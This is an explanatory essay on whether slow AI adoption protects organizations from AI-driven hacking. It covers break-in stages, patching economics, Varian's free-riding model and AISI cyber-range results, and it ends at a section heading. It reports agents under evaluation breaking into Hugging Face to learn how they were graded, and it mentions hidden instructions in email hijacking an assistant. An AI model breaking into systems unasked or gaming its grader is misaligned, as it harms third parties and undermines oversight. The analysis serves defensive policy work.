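# AI-driven hacking of organizations that do not use AI

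## The claim that slow adoption of AI limits its dangers

Much of the newer work done with artificial intelligence (AI) uses agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, where users type instructions to a computer. The user sets a goal, and the agent takes a step, reads the result, and picks the next step until it finishes or gives up. Companies use agents to write software and do office work. The same abilities can also be used for hacking, which means getting into a computer without its owner's permission.

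AI-driven hacking takes two forms, and both can affect organizations that have never bought or approved an AI product. In a directed attack, a person uses AI to break into a system. In an undirected intrusion, an AI agent breaks into a system that no one told it to attack, perhaps as a shortcut to finishing another task.

This possibility bears on a wider dispute about how dangerous AI is. One fear is loss of control, where the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Some writers doubt this will happen, partly because hospitals, utilities and governments adopt new technology slowly, which leaves time to notice and fix problems.

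### Why progress in AI need not bring harm at the same speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

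They distinguish four things that people often run together. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products that businesses and consumers can use. Adoption is the decision to use a product, which here means an organization's own decision to use AI in its work. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy, which may require firms to reorganize and legislatures to change the law. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but it cannot make a hospital rewrite its procedures that quickly.

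Electricity is the model case for slow adoption. Early factories drew power from one large steam engine through shafts and belts, and owners gained little by replacing the engine with an electric motor or generator. The gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers, which took about 40 years. In the conference lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) put AI at the start of the same process. He thinks the reorganization has hardly begun even in software engineering, where workers took to AI agents early.

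He also offered a reason why organizations might be right to wait. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, measuring accuracy (how often a model got a task right) separately from reliability. Reliability covered whether an agent gives the same result each time, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell when it has failed, and fails in ways that people can repair. Accuracy rose steeply over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

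Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly in fields where mistakes can ruin or end lives. They had earlier collected about 50 applications in which organizations use statistical predictions, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about individuals. Most relied on simple methods that are decades old. They considered safety a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave in every situation, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add their own requirements.

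From this they conclude that AI's benefits and harms arise mainly when people use it, and much less when researchers develop it, so a sudden leap in what models can do does not bring an equally sudden leap in harm. Firms, professions and governments make many decisions between an advance in capability and any resulting harm, and each is a chance to refuse, delay or add a safeguard.

### The sepsis tool

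Their example comes from hospitals. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a tool that gave each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They found that the tool had a 63% probability of ranking a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not, where random guessing would give 50%. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

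Epic's own figure had been 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The tool had in effect learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognized. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a related error, which is that the tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A useful warning has to work without that information.

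The case is good evidence that success in testing can be misleading. It is much weaker evidence that hospitals wait for proof that a tool works, because hundreds of them installed this one before anyone outside the company had properly evaluated it. The model's complexity, which Narayanan and Kapoor blame, does not seem to be the whole problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version was a form of logistic regression, a simple, old method.

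Epic's second version, from 2022, uses a more complex technique that combines many decision trees. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems, a clear improvement on the first version. Staff would still have to look into 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. By August 2025 the new version was running in 731 hospitals, again before any outside study across several health systems, while more than 100 organizations kept the old one. Hospitals' slowness to replace existing software therefore doesn't mean they always vet new software carefully.

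### Trust before power

Trust connects slow adoption with loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a causal sequence in which AI systems become more capable, greater capability brings them more power, and people then lose control of them. They accept that capability will keep growing, but propose limiting the power that capable systems acquire. They think organizations already do much of this as part of ordinary business.

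A system that takes commands too literally fails at minor errands long before anyone would let it make important decisions, because it has to do a long series of unimportant jobs first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, its owner shuts it down and has it redesigned. A smarter system might behave well while people are watching and misbehave once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a serious engineering problem that developers can look for in testing and organizations can contain with familiar security practices, such as least privilege, which gives each program or person only the access its task requires.

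Critics have mostly disputed the claim that adoption is slow. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that individuals do not wait for their institutions. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor interpret the medical evidence differently in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two figures appear to measure different uses, and neither shows how often doctors let AI make the decision.

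Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, denies that AI must be trusted before it gets access to consequential decisions, because it already has such access. Its main example is the US armed forces. This does not fully answer the original argument, since Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, but it does show how much their account of cautious adopters leaves out.

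### The objection from hacking

Even if every hospital and utility were as cautious about adopting AI as the argument supposes, hackers could still use AI against them. A hospital's managers and regulators decide which tools the hospital installs, but they have no control over which tools an attacker uses. AI still does harm only when somebody runs it, but that person need not belong to the organization harmed, and the argument relies entirely on that organization's reluctance to use AI. An AI system that nobody has come to trust with minor tasks might therefore gain access to important ones through hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on slow adoption to prevent deliberate misuse, for which they propose stronger security, but their account of how AI systems gain power does assume that an owner grants it.

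AI can thus affect an organization through tools that the organization installs or through access that it never granted. When the sepsis tool raised false alerts, it was operating within limits that the hospital had set, and the hospital could switch it off. An organization hacked with AI can limit the AI only through its own security. It may not know that AI is involved, and it cannot switch the AI off because someone else controls it.

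An organization that has not put AI into the system in question is a non-adopter for that system, even if its suppliers use AI. Few organizations write their own software, so a utility may keep AI out of its control room and still run programs that a supplier wrote or maintains with AI's help. Declining AI closes the first route for the tools the utility chooses itself. Whether it affects the second route depends on how break-ins work.

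### How a break-in proceeds

To hack a water company that uses no AI in its offices or plants, an attacker, human or machine, first has to find a way in. One way is to deceive an employee. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords, usually works. The attacker searches social media for personal details, picks a target, writes a message that fits, and logs in with the password the target gives away. An AI model that helps with one of these steps may be unable to detect that it is part of an attack, since a persuasive email for a swindler looks much like one for a marketing department. The attacker may also get in without deceiving anyone, by finding a faulty machine that is reachable from the internet, such as the server staff use to connect from home.

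The first foothold is often of little use by itself. A clerk's account may give access only to the clerk's email and perhaps some shared folders. The attacker therefore tries to gain more rights, for instance by finding an administrator's password in a forgotten file or using a second flaw that lets an ordinary user act as an administrator.

With those rights the attacker moves to other machines. Computers inside one organization commonly accept connections from each other that they would block from outside, and passwords saved on one often work on another. This stage can determine how serious the incident becomes. If a water company keeps its office network separate from the computers that run its pumps, an intruder in the billing department's systems may never reach those computers.

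Last, the attacker takes or damages something. Criminals often copy private records, or use ransomware to scramble an organization's files and demand payment for the key. Other attackers may want to spy undetected or shut down equipment.

Programs have long automated individual steps of an attack, such as scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, while people linked the steps together. AI agents can do some of this linking. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes them as improving at every phase of an attack and linking the phases without human help. Researchers measure these abilities mainly with capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is a closed network that imitates a real organization's,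 where the agent must complete several stages in a row.

### Flaws, known and unknown

At most of the stages, an intruder can use a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A flaw is a vulnerability even if no one has tried to use it. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard, because many flaws only crash a program and give the intruder nothing. ExploitGym tests this step alone. SANS (2026), a cybersecurity training organization, describes it as a system for evaluating whether an agent can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit.

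A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. Even a diligent customer has no patch to install and must rely on other defenses to stop or detect an intruder.

An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a fix available, that remains open on machines that haven't been updated. Attackers can sometimes find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the fix. Releasing a fix therefore protects customers who install it at once but leaves the rest in more danger than before. Installing it is often harder than it sounds, since a hospital or a waterworks may have to take equipment out of service and check that everything still runs afterwards. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, alarmed the industry in April 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak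 spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported one industry veteran's view that the real problem was fixing such weaknesses, not finding them.

For N-days, institutional slowness increases the danger rather than limiting it as Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The testing and approvals that keep an unproven AI tool out of a hospital can also delay a security patch, and until the patch is installed, the hospital remains vulnerable to anyone with a working exploit.

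## The argument that hacking makes an organization's own choice irrelevant

A hospital with an unpatched server is open to attack whether or not its staff use AI. It is a short step from there to the claim that the hospital's decision about AI makes no difference to its safety, but that step relies on assumptions that are easy to miss. Written out, the premises are these:

1. AI can do a useful share of the work of breaking into computers.
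2. People will use it against organizations that have not adopted AI, or agents will break into them unasked.
3. Those organizations run computers that outsiders can reach and that contain vulnerabilities.
4. Their defenses will fail against some of the additional attacks.
5. AI tools inside an organization create no extra ways to break in.
6. AI tools used for defense prevent more break-ins than the organization's own use of AI causes.

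Premises 1 to 4 are enough for the weakest conclusion, that declining AI does not guarantee safety. The stronger conclusion that declining AI gives no protection at all also needs premise 5, because if an AI assistant creates a way in, an organization without the assistant avoids that danger. A third conclusion, that declining AI leaves an organization worse off than adopting it would, needs premise 6. It can hold even if premise 5 is false, since a good defensive tool might more than make up for the ways in that other AI tools create.

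Evidence that AI can break into a waterworks therefore supports only the claim that declining to use AI does not guarantee safety. It does not show whether the waterworks would be safer with AI or without it.

### Why attackers might turn to neglected targets

Few people now dispute that AI can do much of the work of hacking. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, predicts that attackers will gain more than defenders in the near term. AI lets an attacker find flaws, write exploits and deceive employees in fewer steps and less time. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install fixes without disrupting anything, which is harder to speed up. The report also warns that there is no widely accepted way to measure how good AI systems are at attack or defense, so the size of the attackers'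 advantage is uncertain.

An attacker who can hack a small waterworks may still have more worthwhile uses for their time. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late. Their managers may have reasonably judged that attackers would not bother with them. A break-in took skilled people at many steps. Those people were scarce, could often earn a comfortable living writing software legally, and risked arrest if they turned to crime. Murphy and Stone conclude that the supply of labor limited the number of attacks, because weak targets far outnumbered the people able to attack them.

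AI could change that calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking into a waterworks costs $20,000 in skilled labor and yields $5,000 on average. A criminal seeking profit wouldn't attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable, even though nothing at the waterworks has changed.

The economist Hal Varian outlines the same logic in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, comparing each side's cost per unit of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender gets a better return on effort than the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it from trying again. If the attacker gets the better return, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps attacking. On this view, cheap AI labor could expose small utilities that, without knowing it, had been spared because attacking them cost too much.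 This reasoning about incentives can't be used to predict how many attacks will follow. A criminal still has to collect a ransom and hide the money, so some small targets may remain unprofitable.

An undirected intrusion is not motivated by profit. An agent that breaks in as a shortcut targets whatever helps it complete its task, which probably puts a company holding test answers or useful software at more risk than a rural waterworks. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the case in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, but as an AI company it is not a typical non-adopter.

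### Reach and resistance

Many organizations that do not use AI still run computers that outsiders can reach. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) give the example of old banking and airline systems on networks. They think there may be a few years of constant hacks because owners will not patch all such systems in time.

Even where an organization's choice about AI has little effect on its risk of being hacked, however, it can do a great deal to lower that risk by making its systems harder to reach. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), which serve the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, advise leaders to ask whether each system needs outside access and to isolate any that can do without it. Most AI-driven attacks cannot reach a pump controller with no network connection, though an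 employee might still carry in an infected memory stick.

Among reachable systems, the result depends partly on how much the defender invests. Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high. For example, if a program has 100 flaws, the defender has fixed 10 and the attacker finds five at random, at least one of the five is almost certainly still open. If the defender has fixed 99, there is only a 5% chance that the attacker's five include the remaining one. Updates to real programs bring new flaws, but the pattern still helps to explain how a company like Google might gain an advantage when both sides use AI, while a school district with one overworked technician falls behind.

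### AI as a way in and as a defense

AI tools create extra ways for attackers to get in, contrary to the argument's premise. An assistant that reads incoming email, for example, might follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a message. The National Academies warn that even AI tools meant to improve security may introduce vulnerabilities, and that attackers might exploit decisions an organization has automated. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) distinguishes the security risks in AI systems themselves from the use of AI to attack systems that contain none. Declining AI gives an organization some protection because it avoids the first kind of risk, though the organization remains open to the second.

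It is hard to settle whether going without AI leaves an organization worse off overall. The National Academies conclude that without AI-enabled defenses, critical infrastructure would face automated attacks on a scale that human defenders cannot handle. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies also urge defenders to use AI because attackers already do. But they put five other steps first: reducing outside connections, patching faster, dealing with unsupported systems, restricting access, and rehearsing for incidents. A utility can take all five without AI. Changing the factory password on its remote-access equipment, for example, is more urgent than buying an AI monitoring tool.

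Both recommendations concern AI used for defense, which a utility could adopt while keeping AI out of its offices and its control room. "Declining AI" is a series of separate decisions, some of which may improve security while others harm it.

### Two water utilities

In an example with invented figures, two water utilities use the same remote-access equipment, which lets engineers log in from home. Each has a 4% chance per year of a break-in through it. One also uses an AI assistant, which creates a separate 1% chance of a break-in.

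The adopter's chance of escaping both dangers is 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.9504, so its chance of at least one break-in is 4.96%. The non-adopter's risk is 4%, so declining the assistant removes about 19% of the adopter's risk. The table shows the case where AI attackers make the shared equipment three times as dangerous, along with two variations.

| Situation | Risk with AI | Risk without AI | Share of the adopter's risk that declining AI removes |
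|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.96% | 4% | 19% |
| AI attackers triple the shared risk | 12.88% | 12% | 7% |
| AI attackers triple both the shared risk and the assistant's risk | 14.64% | 12% | 18% |
| AI attackers triple the shared risk, and AI defense halves it for the adopter | 6.94% | 12% | None |

When only the shared risk triples, the non-adopter is still safer than the adopter, by 0.88 percentage points compared with 0.96 before. Declining AI brings almost the same benefit, but that benefit is now small compared with the risk from the shared equipment. A manager who relied on avoiding AI now faces three times the old risk.

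The fall from 19% to 7% also depends on the assumption that attackers' new abilities don't help them exploit the assistant. If the risk from the assistant triples too, declining AI removes 18% of the adopter's risk, close to the original 19%.

AI defense reverses the ranking of the two utilities. At the original 4% shared risk, a defensive tool would have to cut that risk by about 24% to offset the assistant's extra danger. At 12%, a cut of about 7% is enough, so a defensive tool can be less effective and still offset the assistant when AI helps attackers more. The adopter would be safer still if it kept the defensive tool and dropped the assistant. Its risk would then fall to 6%, provided the tool itself gave attackers no way in.

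The calculation assumes that the two routes are independent and that attackers are equally interested in both utilities. It also counts every break-in as equally bad, though an assistant with access to many files might make a break-in more damaging, and a monitoring tool might catch an intruder before much harm occurs. The calculation also leaves out the equipment's maker, who could lower the risk for both utilities by finding and fixing the flaw.

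### When one organization's security depends on others

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that one party's actions bring to others who had no say in them. Externalities are common in security. A supplier's careless programming exposes its customers to attack, and hackers can use one firm's unprotected computer to attack other firms. Murphy and Stone note that a company rarely has to pay for the harm its customers suffer when it leaks their data, so it may be in the company's own interest to spend too little on preventing leaks.

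In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls working at an investment bank in January 2003, when a self-spreading program called SQL Slammer crippled much of the internet. The bank disconnected from the internet for a week while it patched the flaw the program exploited. Healey thinks AI may soon bring back such incidents, which depend more on a widespread flaw than on cleverly deceiving one victim.

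Varian treats reliability as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. People can therefore free ride, leaving the work to others. How bad this problem gets depends on how individual efforts combine, and Varian uses the defense of a city to show three possibilities. In the total effort case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work on a single wall. In the weakest link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point. In the best shot case, there are several walls and safety depends only on the highest.

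In Varian's model, party *i* gains a value *vᵢ* if the system works and pays *cᵢ* for each unit of effort *xᵢ*. With two parties, its expected payoff is

*P*(*F*(*x₁*, *x₂*)) *vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*

where *P* is the probability that the system works, and *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts. A party whose effort counts will keep adding to it until the next unit costs as much as the extra safety is worth to that party alone. It ignores what the extra safety is worth to anyone else.

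Suppose, again with invented figures, that one company would lose $20 million if a shared system failed and another would lose $10 million. Failure is certain if neither spends anything on prevention, and each $1 million spent cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 63%. Acting alone, the first company would stop spending when the chance of failure reached 5%, and the second would stop at 10%. If their efforts add up, the first company does all the spending and the second free rides, leaving a 5% chance of failure when 3.3% would be best for the two together. If the chance of failure depends only on the smaller effort, the first company gains nothing by spending more than the second, and the chance is 10% when 6.7% would be best.

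Varian also shows that when some parties find the effort harder than others do, adding more parties makes a total-effort system more reliable, because one of them will probably find the work easy. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the party that finds the work hardest sets the level of effort for everyone.

A fix for shared software resembles the best-shot case, since one good repair can serve every customer who installs it. A network that links many small utilities is closer to the weakest-link case, since one poorly defended utility can expose the others. Whatever a utility without AI decides for itself, its security may therefore improve when its supplier uses AI and worsen when a neighboring utility neglects its defenses. The National Academies use the term "herd immunity" for the protection organizations could give each other by sharing information about threats,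 and say this will need new incentives and investment.

Liability is one such incentive. When preventing failure depends on the parties' total effort, Varian would charge the other parties' losses to whoever can prevent failure most cheaply. That party then counts everyone's losses as its own and makes the right amount of effort. When prevention depends on the weakest effort, this does not work in general, because everyone has to take care. A negligence rule, which makes a party pay only if its effort fell below a standard set by a court, works better.

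An AI agent that escapes from a test seems to fit the rule for efforts that add up, because its developer can restrain it far more cheaply than every possible victim can protect itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argued after the Hugging Face break-in that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. In a directed attack, the culprit may be anonymous or abroad, and a court may have only the supplier and the victim before it. A negligence rule looks more useful in those cases.

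### Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to Derek Thompson

Narayanan and Kapoor discussed hacking in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026). In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson praised their original essay and agreed that it seemed to fit much of the evidence so far, but asked what would follow if it were wrong.

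In April, Thompson wrote in *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived* that Claude Mythos appeared so skilled at hacking that Anthropic's safety and monitoring methods did not seem enough to prevent a catastrophe if hundreds of millions of people could use it. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarize his wider argument, AI develops abilities that even its makers do not foresee, so it could quickly become dangerous in many new fields. Past technologies would then be a poor guide, and governments could be justified in stopping companies from selling products they consider too dangerous.

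Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker need not wait for any organization to adopt AI. They say their prediction of slow change is about jobs and the economy. Their view of deliberate misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

They place the main defenses outside the AI model. They do not expect training a model to refuse harmful requests to work reliably, because the model is often given only one innocent-looking step of an attack. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends protecting the targets of attacks with email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorized access, and staff training. They offer the same defenses against misalignment, where an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user.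 A well-secured waterworks can resist an AI intruder whether a criminal is directing it or it is acting on its own. This matters for loss of control, because these defenses can work even against an AI that never needed anyone's trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to help defenders. Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge amounts of odd input to see what makes it fail. Anyone can download fuzzers and similar tools, which have for years found vulnerabilities on a scale no person could match. Yet they became core tools of defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet went through a rough period, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They don't expect a smooth transition this time either, and say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies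 are at real risk.

The fuzzer is an imperfect precedent. It only finds faults. Someone else has to write the exploit and carry out the break-in, and AI agents can increasingly do both. Fuzzers are also most useful to people who can change the software. A waterworks usually can't rewrite its remote-access program and depends on the supplier to fix it.

### Resilience and restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their objection to restricting AI by comparing it with nuclear weapons. Governments have had some success in limiting nuclear weapons because they can't easily be made without enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. Its core techniques are well known, and Narayanan and Kapoor say open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Keeping hacking ability scarce would therefore require increasingly strict controls, perhaps including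 licenses for each new release, and one technical breakthrough or leak could still defeat them.

Opponents of such restrictions also object on principle that they act on predicted harms, burden companies that have not attacked anyone, and may bypass ordinary lawmaking. They cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. Courts and later officials undid those limits, and online banking and commerce came to depend on encryption.

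Restrictions can also hinder defenders. According to CEPA's *Cybersecurity: Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands*, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate the break-in with Western commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They instead ran a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some limits. They agree that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, if governments do it well. For the longer term, they want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools, power grids and small businesses, and they want rewards for finding product flaws to extend well beyond the technology industry.

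### Defense has to spread too

For hacking, this reply replaces the argument about slow adoption with one about defense. Slow adoption remains relevant only to the AI tools that hospitals and utilities install themselves.

Better security also has to spread through organizations, which is a problem for the new argument. Murphy and Stone object that talk of a balance between attack and defense assumes defenders will invest soon enough, and many do not. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, calls for every business that uses software to strengthen its defenses, ideally within a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to take decades to absorb AI. Patching a server is a much smaller job than rebuilding a factory around electric motors, but tight budgets and fear of disruption can delay both.

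In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 Persuasion interview, Narayanan said that bottlenecks delay AI's effects, "both good and bad". That is plausible for AI in a workplace, but when a criminal hacks a county hospital, the hospital faces most of the bottlenecks.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognize part of this problem. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and many separate organizations to act together, and they think the US government is bad at organizing such work. They treat this as a reason to improve government, but it is also a reason to doubt that the defenses will be ready in time.

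Their critics may want the same defenses. The post *AI is not normal technology* rejects their overall view of AI but concedes that their policies on resilience could still be sound. The National Academies also expect resilience to matter more than restriction in the long run, when defenders could benefit from knowing their own networks better than any attacker does. They are more worried about the years before then, and think limiting access to the strongest models might give defenders more time.

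By September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were also asking more of AI companies. In their essay on loss-of-control incidents, they argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They call for better methods, practical tools, and standards that make companies use them. These defenses are still outside the model, but its developer is responsible for them. A utility that doesn't use AI would depend on them but couldn't choose or inspect them.

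A delay helps some organizations more than others. Anthropic gave a few companies, including Microsoft and Apple, early access to Mythos so they could find and repair flaws in important software. A few months may be enough for them, but a utility that must schedule a shutdown to install the repair may still be running the old version when an open-weight model with similar abilities appears.

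## Tests of AI attackers on practice networks

The hacking objection depends on the premise that AI can do a useful share of the work of breaking into computers. Researchers can test this directly by giving an AI model a goal in a practice network, or cyber range, and recording how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023, has run several generations of models through the same network, so its results also show how quickly the models are improving.

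### The office network

AISI's main practice network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office systems. It has about 20 computers in four subnets, or separate sections of the network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely. The network's weaknesses are common, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and none of them depends on the company using AI.

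The testers give the model access to the network and tell it to attack. It works without human help until it reaches the goal or uses up its 100 million tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads or writes.

No model had finished the attack before April 2026. That month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model had finished it in three of ten attempts, completing 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two of ten attempts a few weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had finished in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six of ten.

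Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% for six. The ranking of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April therefore means little, and even the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck. It is much more certain that some models can now finish the attack, because one success is enough to show that.

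Long attacks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If every step were equally difficult, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish a 32-step attack three times in ten, and at about 98% to finish six times in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, but accumulating errors may still explain why slightly better reliability can greatly increase the number of completed attacks.

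AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack, but gives no figure for how many experts would succeed. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that compared an AI system called ARTEMIS directly with people. ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten human participants on a university network of 8,000 machines.

In its successful runs on the office network, Mythos Preview went from a first foothold to full control without human guidance or any cooperation from the target. AISI judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly defended business networks once someone has given it access, but did not conclude that AI can hack any company.

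### From one generation to the next

AISI has too few practice networks to fit a trend to them, so it tracks longer-term trends with a collection of shorter hacking tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, having timed experts on more than a third of them. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

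In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing just under threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, so the collection no longer contains tasks hard enough to find the model's limit. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models mark a faster trend or a single jump.

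Those figures come from tests that AISI limits to only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old models with new ones. A better-funded attacker could use more tokens and would get further. On the office network, performance was still improving when models reached their limit of 100 million tokens.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, report a slightly earlier improvement, by a factor of 16 to 25, when an existing hacking agent called cochise used models that appeared from around November 2025. If that factor applies to its success rate, the agent can't have succeeded more than about 6% of the time with earlier models, and it succeeded fairly often with the newer ones.

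Open-weight models trail the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developer, by some months. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two groups. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model tested, got about as far through the office attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. On shorter tasks, the gap was four months. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. The same month, AISI and its US counterpart found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading US closed models.

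The prices are relevant to the argument that small targets used to be protected because attacking them took expensive human labor. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Even the most expensive run costs far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. But none of these models had finished the attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, so a criminal using it would still need a skilled person or a better model for the rest. The prices also exclude the cost of finding a target and getting into its network.

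### The industrial network

AISI also has a practice network called "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. The attacker has to get through ordinary office computers to reach operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the attack as having seven steps.

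The industrial attack has far fewer steps than the office attack but has proved harder for models. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April failed to complete it. That version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts in May.

Claude Mythos 5, a later model, did not finish. It reached two of the milestones involving industrial equipment and none of the other five, according to AISI results that Anthropic published in the model's system card (the developer's report on its abilities and risks). AISI had tested early versions of the model and drew no strong conclusion from the result.

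| Model | Office network (32 steps) | Industrial network (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, April and May 2026 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos 5, early versions, June 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not completed, two milestones reached |

These results are a warning to waterworks, but not a reliable estimate of their risk. They show that at least one model can sometimes cross from office computers to industrial controls in a practice network. However, the tests used only one network design, and the equipment in a real plant may be older, more unusual and more fragile. A mistake in a real plant might also stop a pump and bring an engineer to investigate, whereas a mistake in the practice network has no consequences for the attacker.

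### Adding basic security

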